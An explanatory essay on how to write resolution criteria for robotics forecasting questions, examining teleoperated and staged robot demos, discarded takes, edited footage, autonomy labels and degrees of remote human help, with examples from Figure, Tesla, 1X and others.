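# Teleoperation, staged demonstrations and resolution criteria for robotics forecasting questions

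## What does a robotics forecasting question have to settle?

"Will a robot load a dishwasher by the end of 2028?" is a forecasting question. People state the probability that the event will happen, and after the deadline somebody declares the answer YES or NO and each forecaster receives a score. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi run questions like this on politics, economics and technology. Household robots suit the format in one way, because everybody knows what a loaded dishwasher looks like, but the evidence is a problem. Most of what the public sees of these robots is demos (public showings of a robot, live or on video), usually filmed by the company that built the robot.

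*US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) describes a demo released on January 27, 2026 by Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. The robot walks to a dishwasher, unloads it, carries the dishes across a full-sized kitchen, stacks them in cabinets, then loads the machine again and starts it. The run lasts four minutes and takes 61 actions. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, it involved "no resets and no human intervention". A trial is one attempt from a stated starting condition. An intervention is any human action, physical or remote, that helps the robot complete its task during a trial. A reset is a person putting the scene or the robot back in order between trials.

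Someone could easily argue for YES because a robot put the dishes in a dishwasher almost three years before the deadline.

Someone who wants to answer NO also has a case. Figure published no trial count or success rate with the video, so an outsider cannot tell whether those four minutes were typical or the one clean run among many attempts. Figure is also the only source for the claim that no operator was steering the robot. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the abilities of robots in early 2026, judged Figure's dishwasher evidence the most complete of any company's, but noted that the robot handled only larger items, not forks or knives, and that Figure had not shown it working in a new kitchen. The people answering YES and NO may agree on everything in the video, but they disagree about what "a robot", "load" and "a dishwasher" mean in the question.

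The question "Will a robot load a dishwasher?" doesn't specify when the robot must do it or whether a person may control it. If the question opens in December 2026, a run from January 2026 might count. An older one might then count too, because Red Hot Cyber's *Figure 02, the robot that loads the dishwasher with precision* (2025) reported an earlier Figure video in September 2025. A remotely controlled run could also count. In October 2025, a Wall Street Journal reporter watched NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, put a few glasses and dishes into a dishwasher. According to DroneXL's retelling (2025), that took five minutes, and a person controlled every action from a distance.

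### The parts of a question

Most people see a question's headline, but the resolution criteria below it are the written conditions that decide how the question settles. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to define terms to the point of pedantry, think through edge cases, and name a fallback in case a data source disappears. They also recommend a test from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, which asks whether a clairvoyant could say definitively that the event did or did not happen. The dishwasher question fails this test because even someone who knew everything that had happened in every kitchen by the end of 2028 would need to know whether the cutlery counts.

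A question also has an opening date, a closing date after which nobody can change a forecast, and a date by which the author expects an answer. Metaculus asks for absolute dates with a time zone, so "by the end of 2028" would become something like "before January 1, 2029, UTC". It strongly discourages edits after the opening date, because an edit could change details on which people have already forecast. Anyone writing a question about robots therefore has to anticipate, before it opens, videos that will be filmed later.

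The resolver is the person, panel or mechanism that applies the criteria. On Metaculus, only the platform's administrators can resolve questions, and the guidelines exclude any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes, unless it is important enough to justify the work. An administrator can't find out in 15 minutes whether someone in the next room was controlling a robot, so the criteria have to rely on evidence that other people publish. Metaculus's approval checklist for moderators also warns against criteria that depend on a person or group saying particular words, unless the words are formal or well-defined terms. "Fully autonomous" in a press release is neither formal nor well defined, so a company's use of the phrase is a poor basis for resolving a question.

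Forecasts are scored after the question resolves. In a prediction market the score is money, since a contract pays out on YES and expires worthless on NO. Elsewhere a common rule is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

### When forecasters read different questions

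Suppose one forecaster takes the dishwasher question to mean "some robot does it on some video" and says 0.95, while another takes it to mean "a household can rely on a robot to do it" and says 0.15. If the resolver says YES, the first scores 0.0025 and the second 0.7225. If the resolver says NO, they score 0.9025 and 0.0225. The two may agree about every fact in robotics. If so, the gap between their scores comes only from which reading the resolver used. The average of their forecasts, 0.55, doesn't estimate the probability of either event.

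A more careful forecaster notices both readings and predicts which one the resolver will use. If q is the probability that the resolver takes the permissive reading, the forecast should be 0.95q + 0.15(1 − q), which is 0.55 at q = 0.5. If a moderator's hint then raises q to 0.75, the forecast also rises to 0.75, but the increase reflects the hint and not any progress in robotics.

Forecasting questions had this problem before household robots. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* uses the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", about a company that runs driverless taxis. One reader would say YES when the company announces the plan, another when it gets permission to test, and a third only when somebody pays for a ride, which may be months later. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat.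 Near the bet's end in 2021, it was unclear what "regularly sell" meant or what counted as a restaurant, and the dispute went to an arbiter. The bet specified a maximum price, but that did not clarify the other terms.

When a question's criteria break down completely, a platform can annul it, cancelling it without an answer. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%. The paper also describes a system that writes questions automatically. An expert checked 100 of its questions by hand, and three needed annulling because data was missing. A US government shutdown had halted one data series, and in the other two cases the permitted sources did not publish the required data. A dishwasher question that depends on a success rate runs the same risk if no company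 ever releases one.

A single spoiled question also matters because, as Bosse and colleagues point out, each question yields only one outcome, so it takes many to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one. If the true chance is always 70%, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by only 0.01 Brier points per question on average, and it takes roughly 340 independent questions for that lead to be two standard errors above zero. Few platforms will ever settle that many questions about household robots, so the outcome of each one they do settle should depend on what robots do.

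### How the robots learn

Most of the robots in these videos learned their chores from a person. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson describes how somebody teleoperates the robot (controls its movements from a distance) through a task hundreds of times. Engineers then train a model on the recordings, after which the robot can do the task.

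To teach a robot to load a dishwasher, an operator typically puts on a virtual-reality headset or holds a pair of hand controllers, and the robot's arms follow the operator's movements. Through the robot, the operator picks up a plate, turns it and slots it into the rack. Many times a second, a computer stores data from the robot's cameras and joint sensors, along with the movement the operator commanded. The full recording is one training demonstration. The team makes many, with different plates and messes.

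Next the engineers fit a policy, the program that turns sensor readings into movements. In the simplest version, training adjusts the settings θ of a neural network π to minimize the sum of ‖π_θ(oₜ) − aₜ‖² over all recorded moments, where oₜ is the sensor readings at moment t and aₜ is the operator's movement at that moment. The network learns, in effect, what the operator would do given the same readings. Companies usually start with a network already trained on text and images, so, as Holson says, it encodes some information about what a teapot is before it trains on the operator's recordings.

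Once the operator lets go, the policy turns live sensor readings into movements, and each movement changes the scene that the next reading captures. In Figure's robot, one network sets joint targets 200 times a second and another handles balance 1,000 times a second. The policy can fail when a small error leads to a situation missing from the recordings. For example, a slightly bad grip may tilt a plate in a way the policy has no example of how to handle. Recording many recoveries from such errors helps, up to a point.

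A robot can learn a narrow skill from little data. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* reports that eight hours of well-chosen training demonstrations produced a working policy for handling packages. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* claims that the model that had already folded towels and sorted packages needed "just new data" to load a dishwasher. So a company can film a robot doing a new chore fairly soon after deciding to. But Holson thinks that each step toward handling more varied situations takes about ten times as much data, which turns days of collection into weeks or months. Some training uses no teleoperation. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, a robot learned to navigate using only video of humans.

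Headsets and operators in a robot laboratory are therefore not a sign of fraud. A team that trains a policy on teleoperated demonstrations will have watched its robot do the chore under human control hundreds of times before the policy first succeeds. But this training method also makes teleoperation easy to pass off as autonomy. The policy is trained to reproduce what the operator did, so a recording of a teleoperated robot looks very much like a recording of a working policy, with the same robot in the same kitchen. Smooth movement in a video is weak evidence that the policy was in control.

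Some companies sell teleoperation openly. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes operators doing housework through NEO and training its network as they work. Tau's robots cleaned a reporter's apartment for MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026). The company tells customers that people steer the robots from its headquarters, and it keeps the price low because it wants the recordings.

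### Autonomy, reliability, generalization

A robot folds a shirt autonomously if its policy chooses all the movements and nobody steers. When the Journal's Joanna Stern tested NEO, it took two minutes to fold a shirt, and she says in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025) that a person with a headset was controlling it. The test shows that the robot's hands are good enough to fold shirts, but it is not evidence of autonomy. Remote assistance falls between teleoperation and full autonomy: a person advises or unblocks a robot that otherwise controls its own movements.

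Reliability is about how often the robot succeeds. The usual measure is the success rate: the share of all counted trials that meet a definition of success fixed in advance. A robot that clears the dinner dishes every evening with a success rate of 95% will botch the job about 18 times a year. At 99.5% it will do so about twice. The unit matters as much as the percentage. If each of the 61 actions in Figure's kitchen run worked 99% of the time, independently and with no chance to recover, the whole run would come off only about 54% of the time. (Robots do recover from some slips, so this is a rough guide.)

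Generalization means succeeding with places, objects or tasks that were not in the training data, such as making a bed in an unfamiliar bedroom. Figure tested this in 30 homes around San Francisco with a newer system, Helix 2.5, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Figure reported on September 17, 2026, that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

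A robot can be strong on one of these and weak on another. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a machine from the French startup Gobano Robotics that, the company claims, worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with a 99.5% success rate. Its only task was to take white towels from a heap and fold them. Figure's robots could work in strangers' bedrooms but failed in nearly half of their trials. If a dishwasher question requires reliability but not generalization, it could resolve YES on a machine that can load only one set of plates into one dishwasher.

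### Once, dependably, on sale

"A robot loaded a dishwasher" is a claim that something happened at least once, so one genuine recording proves it, however many other trials failed. "Robots can load dishwashers dependably" is a claim about how often robots succeed, which no single video can establish, even an honest one. "You can buy a robot that loads the dishwasher" is a claim about what is for sale, and an order page may settle it without showing how well the robot works.

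These events don't always come in that order with long gaps between them, though people tend to assume they do. Waymo did follow that order. Holson points out that its cars were driving on roads in 2009 and that he could not buy a ride until 2024. Home robots, however, have been offered for sale before they were dependably autonomous. Fortune (2025) reported that 1X was taking preorders for NEO at $20,000 although the robot had performed none of the tasks in the Journal's test by itself. A more recent Czech article, SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, says that the first owners will get a robot that does only basic chores alone, and that they can book a remote expert for the rest. Dependable autonomy is supposed to come later, partly through data from the customers' homes.

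The maker of the Flourish 1, a $3,555 robot, lists loading the dishwasher among its chores. Digital Trends' *Flourish 1 promises to learn household chores in 30 minutes* reports that preorders for an initial 50 units opened on September 29, 2026, with deliveries scheduled to begin in December. The announcement does not establish which items the robot can handle safely or how often a person has to step in. Even "on sale" can mean that a company is taking refundable deposits or preorders, that it is delivering robots, or that any shopper can have one next week. DeGeurin writes in December 2026 that humanoids from LG and Weave Robotics are for sale, and describes them as very much early-adopter products.

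The answer to the 2028 question depends more on which of these claims it tests than on any forecast of technical progress. If one autonomous run on a company's own video is enough, and earlier events count, the answer was already YES in September 2025, when Figure showed its first dishwasher video. If a preorder for a robot advertised as loading dishwashers is enough, the answer was YES by the end of September 2026. It is much less clear whether a robot can do the job dependably in kitchens it has never encountered. Figure's trials in 30 homes come closest to testing this, but they did not include a dishwasher.

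## What can a robot video hide?

Anyone who settles the dishwasher question from a video has to guess at what the video leaves out. Somebody in the next room may have controlled the robot. The film-makers may have cut out a stumble, sped up the footage, discarded nineteen failed attempts or set out the plates at just the right spacing. Occasionally the robot in the video does not exist. Much of this is ordinary film-making, and a company can do nearly all of it without stating anything false. A forecaster still has to tell these practices apart, because a hidden operator undermines a claim of autonomy, while discarded attempts undermine only a claim of reliability.

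### An operator out of frame

In January 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted a video of the company's humanoid robot, Optimus, pulling a T-shirt out of a basket and folding it neatly. A viewer with the handle TeslaLisa noticed a glove at the edge of the frame. It was a control glove worn by a person standing just out of shot, and Optimus was copying that person's hand movements. According to New Atlas' *Busted*, Musk disclosed this in a second post about 23 minutes after the first and about 20 minutes after TeslaLisa pointed out the glove.

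Fortune (2024) described the video as an attempt to make the robot seem more advanced than it was. That is a guess about motive, and Musk did correct the impression within half an hour. But a viewer found the glove first, and if the camera had pointed slightly to one side, the video would have contained no sign of an operator.

Tesla's "We, Robot" party in October 2024 was live, so what guests saw could not have been edited. Optimus robots walked among the guests, served drinks, posed for photographs and played rock, paper, scissors. When a guest asked the robot at the bar about remote control, the answer was "Today, I am assisted by a human," according to a clip quoted in Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’*. Tesla did not tell the crowd this. The following Wednesday, Optimus engineer Milan Kovac wrote on X that "of course they were human assisted to some extent", as Axios' *Tesla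 Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024) reports. A day later, Tesla posted a video of Optimus walking around a Tesla facility, with text claiming that the robot could now explore unseen spaces autonomously. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) repeats a Los Angeles Times report that Musk had asked for the robots at short notice, so the operators may have been a late improvisation.

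Even people in the room had only indirect clues that humans were operating the robots. The NESS's *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), a blog post based on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, reports that he and other roboticists could tell at once from the way the arms moved. Each robot also had a different voice and replied immediately, with gestures. heise online's *We, Robots* notes that one robot got muddled over the word "autonomous", which a language model would be unlikely to do. According to The NESS, however, the robots must have been walking on their own, because keeping balance takes moment-to-moment feedback that an operator does not receive.

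Clues like these go out of date. On November 27, 2026, the Chinese manufacturer Unitree posted a video of humanoids copying their operators' whole-body movements as they ran, punched and somersaulted. Unitree puts the delay at 80 to 100 milliseconds, though UA.News' *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* notes that the company has not disclosed how it calculated its figures. The robot's own software presumably still balances it, but a viewer can no longer conclude that nobody is steering a robot because it can run. Viewers also can't see a lag of a tenth of a second when the video shows the robot without the operator.

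It is still unclear why an Optimus robot fell over at a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025. The event, *The Future of Autonomy Visualized*, was held in a showroom on December 6 and 7. The robot was handing out water bottles when it knocked some of them over, raised both hands toward its head and fell backward. Electrek (2025) interpreted this as an operator pulling off a virtual-reality headset while the robot copied the gesture. Jalopnik's *Tesla Robot Teleoperator Crashes Out In Hilarious Fashion* treated the operator as a fact. The evidence is that the gesture looked like someone removing a headset, and that Tesla had used hidden operators at an earlier event and had trained Optimus with workers in headsets. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that nobody outside Tesla knows what happened and that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. BGR's *Tesla Optimus Robot's Public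 Failure Has To Be Seen To Be Believed* also calls the headset theory speculation and reports no comment from Tesla or Musk.

Teleoperation is a reasonable inference here, but nobody has confirmed it. The policy could also have learned the gesture along with the task if some training recordings ran on until the operator took the headset off, though nobody has produced evidence for that either.

Some viewers drew the same conclusion about Figure five months later, in May 2026, when the company livestreamed humanoids sorting packages at its headquarters. One robot seemed to touch its head, and they thought it was copying an operator who was touching a headset. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, denied that anyone was teleoperating the robots. He said that a robot sometimes moves its left hand up and out of the way, and that it does this whenever it turns left for packages, according to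 Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots sort packages without intervention*. This explanation is better than a bare denial because anyone with the recording can check it. If the movement recurs in the same form thousands of times, that would be evidence that a policy was controlling the robot, though an operator could still have taken over occasionally.

### The case for teleoperation

There are decent reasons to have a person operate a humanoid robot. Humanoids are heavy and can hurt someone by falling over, and The NESS argues that autonomous control was not yet reliable enough for a crowd. Using an operator may have been the responsible choice at a party where drinks were served. Viewers can also learn about the machine from a teleoperated demo. In a research note quoted by Axios, Morgan Stanley's Adam Jonas saw the party as a display of "degrees of freedom and agility".

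Some companies sell remote control as a feature, so they have nothing to gain by hiding the operator. In October 2026, Honda brought an avatar robot that lets a person do hands-on work remotely to the Japanese trade show CEATEC (Ubergizmo, *Honda Demonstrates Its AI-Assisted Avatar Robot at CEATEC 2026*, 2026). Unitree promotes its body-copying system for complex remote work and data collection.

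New Atlas accepted that Optimus's hardware looked capable of fine movements, but objected that many other humanoids could do the same with a human operating them. It was still unclear what Optimus could do by itself. Hubicki similarly complained that party guests who didn't know about the operators would have thought Tesla was years further ahead in autonomous control than it was. Labeling a video as teleoperated solves most of this problem, because viewers can then give credit for the hardware without assuming that the robot controlled itself.

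### Scripts, actors and invented robots

A robot can also play back a scripted motion, a sequence of joint positions that engineers have stored, without an operator or a policy. Robot dances are often made this way. At "We, Robot", several Optimus units danced in a kind of glass box, and heise online wrote that it was completely unclear how much of that they could do without a human double in the background.

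A scripted robot can also do chores, as long as every object is exactly where the engineers expected it. If someone moves a plate ten centimeters, the hand misses it. But if nothing has moved, a script and a policy can look identical on video, and the maker can truthfully label the scripted performance "no teleoperation."

Viewers can also mistake a scripted performance for a malfunction. In a July 2026 TikTok video, a humanoid raised its arms in a martial-arts guard, went for the people around it and aimed kicks at its human colleagues. Many viewers thought it was malfunctioning. The robot's controllers had choreographed the whole sequence to show off how well it moved, according to Mehr News' *روبات انساننما به همکارانش حمله کرد*.

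A video can hide the fact that there is no robot. When Tesla announced its humanoid in August 2021, the dancer on stage was obviously an actor in a bodysuit. A video that Qualia, a small robotics software company, posted in June 2026 was harder to judge. It showed a humanoid washing dishes in a kitchen, and the caption claimed that the company's models make a robot work on a real manual task, "on the floor, not in a demo". The movements were so lifelike that viewers asked whose robot it was. Futurism's *Bot What It Seems* reproduces the reply from Qualia's founder, Fabian Kerj: "The humanoid is not a real robot." He also wrote "Got your attention tho" and explained that Qualia builds training infrastructure and no hardware.

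Qualia had some credibility at the time because Google had recently picked it for a robotics program. Google's *Powering the future of robotics in Europe* describes the program as a three-month accelerator that gives early-stage startups access to its AI tools. A place in an accelerator doesn't show that a startup's advertising is accurate. The case is awkward for a resolver because the video shows almost exactly what a dishwashing question would cover, and for a while the founder's candor was the only evidence against a plausible YES. If nobody had asked, or if Kerj had kept quiet, a resolver with 15 minutes would have had to work out from the pictures alone that the machine wasn't real.

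### Cuts and speed

New York University roboticist Ludovic Righetti says in the university's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot* that if no single shot captures a whole task, the robot is usually not performing it well. In a video Tesla used to present Optimus, he counted only one shot that lasted more than a few seconds, and it showed the robot walking slowly on flat ground. Every other shot changed after two or three seconds. He adds that scientific papers in his field always require uncut footage.

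Cuts can hide how often a robot fails. Suppose a chore has ten steps and the robot completes each one 70% of the time, with no chance to recover from a mistake. It will complete all ten in a row in only 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of its attempts, so a crew that wants one unbroken recording should expect to film about 35 attempts. If the crew can cut between steps, it can film each step until it works, which takes about 14 single-step attempts in total. The edited video shows the whole chore, even though the robot almost never completes it in one run. A cut can also hide an intervention, such as a hand straightening a plate, or a switch from the policy to an operator and back.

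Changes to a video's speed are easier to make and often easier to notice. In footage played at double speed, people in the background move unnaturally fast and a dropped spoon falls as if gravity were four times as strong. But editors can also speed up some parts more than others, which shortens long pauses and leaves fewer clues. Epoch AI thought SkildAI's robot looked at least three times slower than a person at putting earphones into their charging case, but the video's variable speed made it hard to be sure.

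Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people at the tasks Epoch AI reviewed, so a kitchen job that takes a person five minutes might take a robot 15 to 50. Played at ten times normal speed, a 50-minute run would fit into a five-minute clip. The delay might not matter to someone who is out all day, but it can decide how a question with a time limit resolves. Speeding up the video can also make a pause hard to notice, even if it was long enough for a person to send the robot advice.

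### The takes nobody sees

A take is a filmed trial. If a robot succeeds with probability p on each take, independently of the others, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success in n takes is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A robot that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of producing at least one usable video within 20 takes, and a 99.5% chance within 50. If each take lasts two minutes, 20 takes require 40 minutes of filming plus time for resets, so a crew could finish in an afternoon.

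| Success rate per take | 1 take | 5 takes | 20 takes | 50 takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A forecaster might start out thinking that a robot is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% success rate. The maker then releases a video of one clean success. If the maker filmed a single take and had promised to publish it whatever happened, the video is nine times as likely to come from the better robot, and the forecaster should raise the probability that the robot is the better one from 50% to 90%. If the maker filmed 20 takes and kept the best, a 90% robot was almost certain to produce such a video, but a 10% robot also had an 88% chance, so the probability should rise only to 1/(1 + 0.88), or about 53%. With 50 takes, it should barely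 rise above 50%. The video looks the same in all three cases, but the right estimate depends on the number of takes, which the maker usually doesn't disclose.

More clips of the same kind don't help much. A robot that succeeds in 10% of its attempts will produce ten clean successes in about 100 takes, enough for a montage that looks like a track record.

The formula simplifies real filming. Engineers fix things between takes, so later attempts may go better than earlier ones. Some failures also repeat. A robot that can't grip a wet glass will drop it on the fiftieth take too, and in such cases extra takes help less than the table suggests. The formula also assumes that the maker discards failures, but some makers publish a few of theirs. When Boston Dynamics showed its Atlas humanoid doing a cartwheel and a backflip in early 2026, it also released behind-the-scenes shots of errors and failed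 movements, according to *Roboți umanoizi care dansează, fac roata și sar pe spate* on the Romanian broadcaster's page Știrile ProTV. In Electrek's opinion, the company's blooper reels never really hurt its credibility. Blooper reels are useful because they show how the robot fails, but they are also selected, and nobody can calculate a success rate from them without a count of all the takes.

### The prepared scene

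Even an unbroken shot can hide much of the work, because the crew may have done it before recording started. They can rinse the plates, space them out on the counter, remove the awkward pan and leave the dishwasher door open, which all make the robot's task easier.

Some preparation is visible to viewers who know to look for it. Epoch AI examined a video in which a robot from the University of California, Berkeley assembles a simple IKEA shelf. The final plank has purpose-built handles, which suggests that the robot could not have gripped it otherwise, and a person puts in all the screws. Other preparation happens during training and leaves no visible trace in the room. In a video from the company Physical Intelligence, a robot orients its key correctly without looking at the keyhole. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the robot had trained on those particular locks.

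Preparing a scene is fair if the claim is about that scene. A laundry can arrange its towels for the machine every day, which makes the arrangement part of the product, but households won't do this for long. Even if a video is uncut and its makers are honest about teleoperation, a forecaster can't tell from those facts whether the robot needed the kitchen to be tidy.

### What long, uncut footage adds

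A long, unbroken shot is the best simple defense against discarded takes. Suppose the maker with 20 takes must now show the robot finishing the whole chore three times in a row in a single shot. A robot that finishes the chore 10% of the time would do this in one take in a thousand, so it has about a 2% chance of producing the video in 20 takes. A robot that finishes 90% of the time would succeed on 73% of takes and almost certainly produce the video. A forecaster who initially gave a 50% chance that the robot was the 90% one should now be at about 98%, compared with 53% after a video of a single clean run.

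Figure came close to this format in 2025, when it published an hour of uncut video of a humanoid sorting packages on a conveyor belt. The robot had to turn each package so that its barcode faced down for the scanner. Epoch AI noted that most robotics videos are short and heavily edited. In Figure's video, it saw the robot struggle occasionally but recover without any prolonged failure, and it estimated reliability in this narrow setting at over 95%.

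Figure's *Scaling Helix* gives measurements from the company's own controlled evaluations, and they show what an hour can reveal that a minute can't. A policy trained on about 10 hours of training demonstrations took 6.84 seconds per package and turned 88.2% of them the right way. One trained on 60 hours took 4.31 seconds and got 94.4% right. In a single minute the weaker policy handles about nine packages and the stronger one about 14. If errors are independent, some 32% of the weaker policy's minutes are flawless, as are 45% of the stronger policy's. An editor could pull a perfect minute out of either. Over a full hour the weaker policy gets about 62 packages wrong out of 526 and the stronger one about 47 out of 835, and a patient viewer can count them. (The fastest and the most accurate versions in Figure's post are also different. The one that reached 4.05 seconds per package had an accuracy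 that Figure gives only as "above 92%".)

Anyone can also time the robot from uncut footage at normal speed, though the footage doesn't settle what human pace to compare it with. Epoch AI judged the robot roughly four times slower than an average worker, whereas Figure wrote that it was approaching human speed. Adcock later gave the human pace as about three seconds per package, which would make the 2025 robot only about a third slower. Epoch AI and Figure must have had different workers in mind or counted differently.

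Figure's livestream in May 2026 went much further, continuing past its planned eight hours. The Rundown Robotics reported more than 140,000 packages in 110 hours of "largely autonomous" sorting, or about one every 2.8 seconds. A company can't discard a bad take that people have already watched live, but it can rehearse in private and start the broadcast when it feels confident. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that Adcock claimed "zero failures" after the first day. In TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight*, the reporter watched only part of the stream but saw a couple of packages go wrong. Adcock presumably meant that no robot broke down, so a question that relied on the word "failure" would need to specify which kind counts.

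The hour-long video and the livestream can't rule out an operator, and the suspicions about the hand movement arose despite all that footage. Neither recording shows that the robot can generalize. Epoch AI found no evidence in the hour-long video that the robot could handle other types or sizes of package, and robotics experts quoted by The Rundown Robotics called the marathon livestream "more like a science project", citing its accuracy and narrow task.

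A video of slow robots can be informative for a related reason. In 2026 the British company Humanoid released one for KinetIQ, its system for coordinating several robots. A robot in a kitchen passes on a person's request, and wheeled robots in a warehouse very slowly put one packet of cocoa and one bottle of oil into a paper bag. Gizmodo's *This Video of Hilariously Slow Robots Putting Olive Oil in a Bag* describes this as rather impressive. According to the article, the robots were slow because they were working out each movement as they went, without an operator or a rehearsed routine. The company was also willing to film a person standing next to them.

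Slowness suggests that nobody has edited the video to make the robot look better. Cutting the shuffling and the long pauses would be the most obvious way to impress people, and when the maker leaves them in, viewers can see how long the robot needs for one bottle. Slowness doesn't prove autonomy, though, because teleoperated robots can be slow too. NEO needed five minutes for a few dishes with a person in control.

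### How makers label their videos

The shirt video changed what makers write on their footage, at least for a while. Gizmodo's *Robot Makers Try to Reassure Public They're Legit* collected examples from the following months. The Chinese company Astribot put "no teleoperation" in the corner of a video of its robot ironing and folding. In March 2024 Adcock wrote that a Figure video had "no teleop" and was filmed at 1.0x speed in one continuous shot. In April, Canada's Sanctuary AI added a slate with the word "autonomous". Tesla itself labeled the video it released after the "We, Robot" party, although, as The NESS observed, viewers still didn't know how many takes it took.

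More than two years later, the practice is patchy. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from the website Token Runner, covers ten videos from six makers. On October 28, 2026, the site checked nine of them for a statement about autonomy, either on the video or on the maker's page. Three, all from Figure, include a claim of autonomy. AGIBOT labeled one video in part. The other five have no statement: three from Boston Dynamics, one from Unitree and one from UBTECH. The site did not check the tenth video, from 1X, because it had no captions to read.

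Ten videos are a small, informal sample, and a different ten could easily give a different split. Unitree labelled another post "Fully Autonomous" only weeks before it launched a robot with no such label. The text of 1X's launch post for NEO has no label, but the video marks certain scenes as the work of AI, and the company's Bernt Børnich wrote that those scenes were "100% autonomous". Still, the count shows that a forecaster in late 2026 can't treat a missing label as an admission that the robot wasn't autonomous. A missing label is some evidence against autonomy, because a company with an autonomous robot has every reason to mention it, but five unlabelled videos from well-known makers suggest that many marketing departments don't bother.

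Existing labels cover less than they seem to. In July 2026 Google promised that a video of robots running its Gemini Robotics 2 model was "real-time footage", a claim that Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reported with some skepticism. The phrase covers only speed. Adcock's wording from March 2024 is among the fullest in use, and if it is true it rules out an operator, altered speed and cuts. It leaves open what the crew did to the room beforehand. None of these labels gives the number of takes, which viewers would need to distinguish a robot that succeeds 10% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time.

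### What a selected video still proves

Even a heavily selected recording, if genuine, proves that the event is physically possible. Selection can make a rare success look routine, but a robot with p = 0 in the formula above would never succeed, no matter how many takes were filmed.

What a robot video shows to be possible depends on who was in control. The shirt video showed only that Optimus's hands could fold a T-shirt when a person guided them. Qualia's video wasn't a recording of a robot, so it showed nothing about robots. If Figure's account of its January 2026 kitchen run is true, a policy can unload and reload a dishwasher in that kitchen, with those dishes.

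## How much human help can a robot receive and still count as autonomous?

A person guided every movement in Tesla's shirt video, while Figure says nobody guided its robot's movements in the January kitchen run. Many robots that companies sell or rent out do part of the work alone, and a person does the rest remotely or in the room. A question that asks for an "autonomous" robot therefore needs to limit human help, which can take several forms.

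### From full control to no help

Continuous teleoperation is the most help a robot can get. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, which draws on a year its author spent inside a robotics laboratory, describes an example from a technology conference. A speaker asked his humanoid robot for a hug, and it hugged him while an operator with a headset controlled the whole movement from just out of the audience's sight.

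If a rule counts only human interventions during a trial, a scripted industrial robot would count as autonomous. Epoch AI gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Nobody operates the arm while it works, but it is replaying a motion that people scripted before the trial.

A person and a program can also share control. Just Tech describes a robot race in which two engineers steered a humanoid by keyboard and remote while two more held a frame that would catch it if it fell. The robot's own software presumably moved its legs.

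Plus One Robotics, which makes software for warehouse picking arms, relies on remote assistance. The arms make most picks without help. When an arm's confidence falls below a threshold, the software alerts a "crew chief", who looks at the robot's view and gives it directions, according to Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving*.

Some problems have to be fixed in person. Loki Robotics' *Robot Field Operator (Zürich, 100%)* (2026) advertises a job troubleshooting and repairing cleaning robots at customers' sites. People also give robots physical help between tasks. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from a container by itself, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first, which is much like a reset.

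A DYNA Robotics robot has worked with almost no human help after the initial instruction. According to Epoch AI, it folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no interventions and a 99.4% success rate. Somebody presumably brought the napkins and took them away, so even in this case a forecasting question would have to state whether that counts as help.

### Advising and driving

Robots that work alone until they get stuck can receive very different kinds of help. Plus One's crew chief advises the arm. At Cognicept, a company in Singapore, remote staff took control of a stuck robot and steered it out of trouble, or corrected its record of where it was. Communications of the ACM reported some years ago that Cognicept expected its operators to cut failure rates from around 25% in some cases to 1%. If they did, the 1% would be the failure rate of the robots and operators together, and the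 robots alone would still fail around 25% of the time in those cases.

The same distinction matters for driverless taxis. SAE International's J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, separates remote assistance, in which a person gives a stuck car information or advice, from remote driving, in which a person steers or brakes. A car that gets advice is still driving itself. Waymo has long described its remote staff as advisers. In 2026 its chief safety officer told the US Senate about remote workers in the Philippines. In Just Tech's retelling, they "step in" when a car can't resolve a situation, a phrase that could mean either kind of help.

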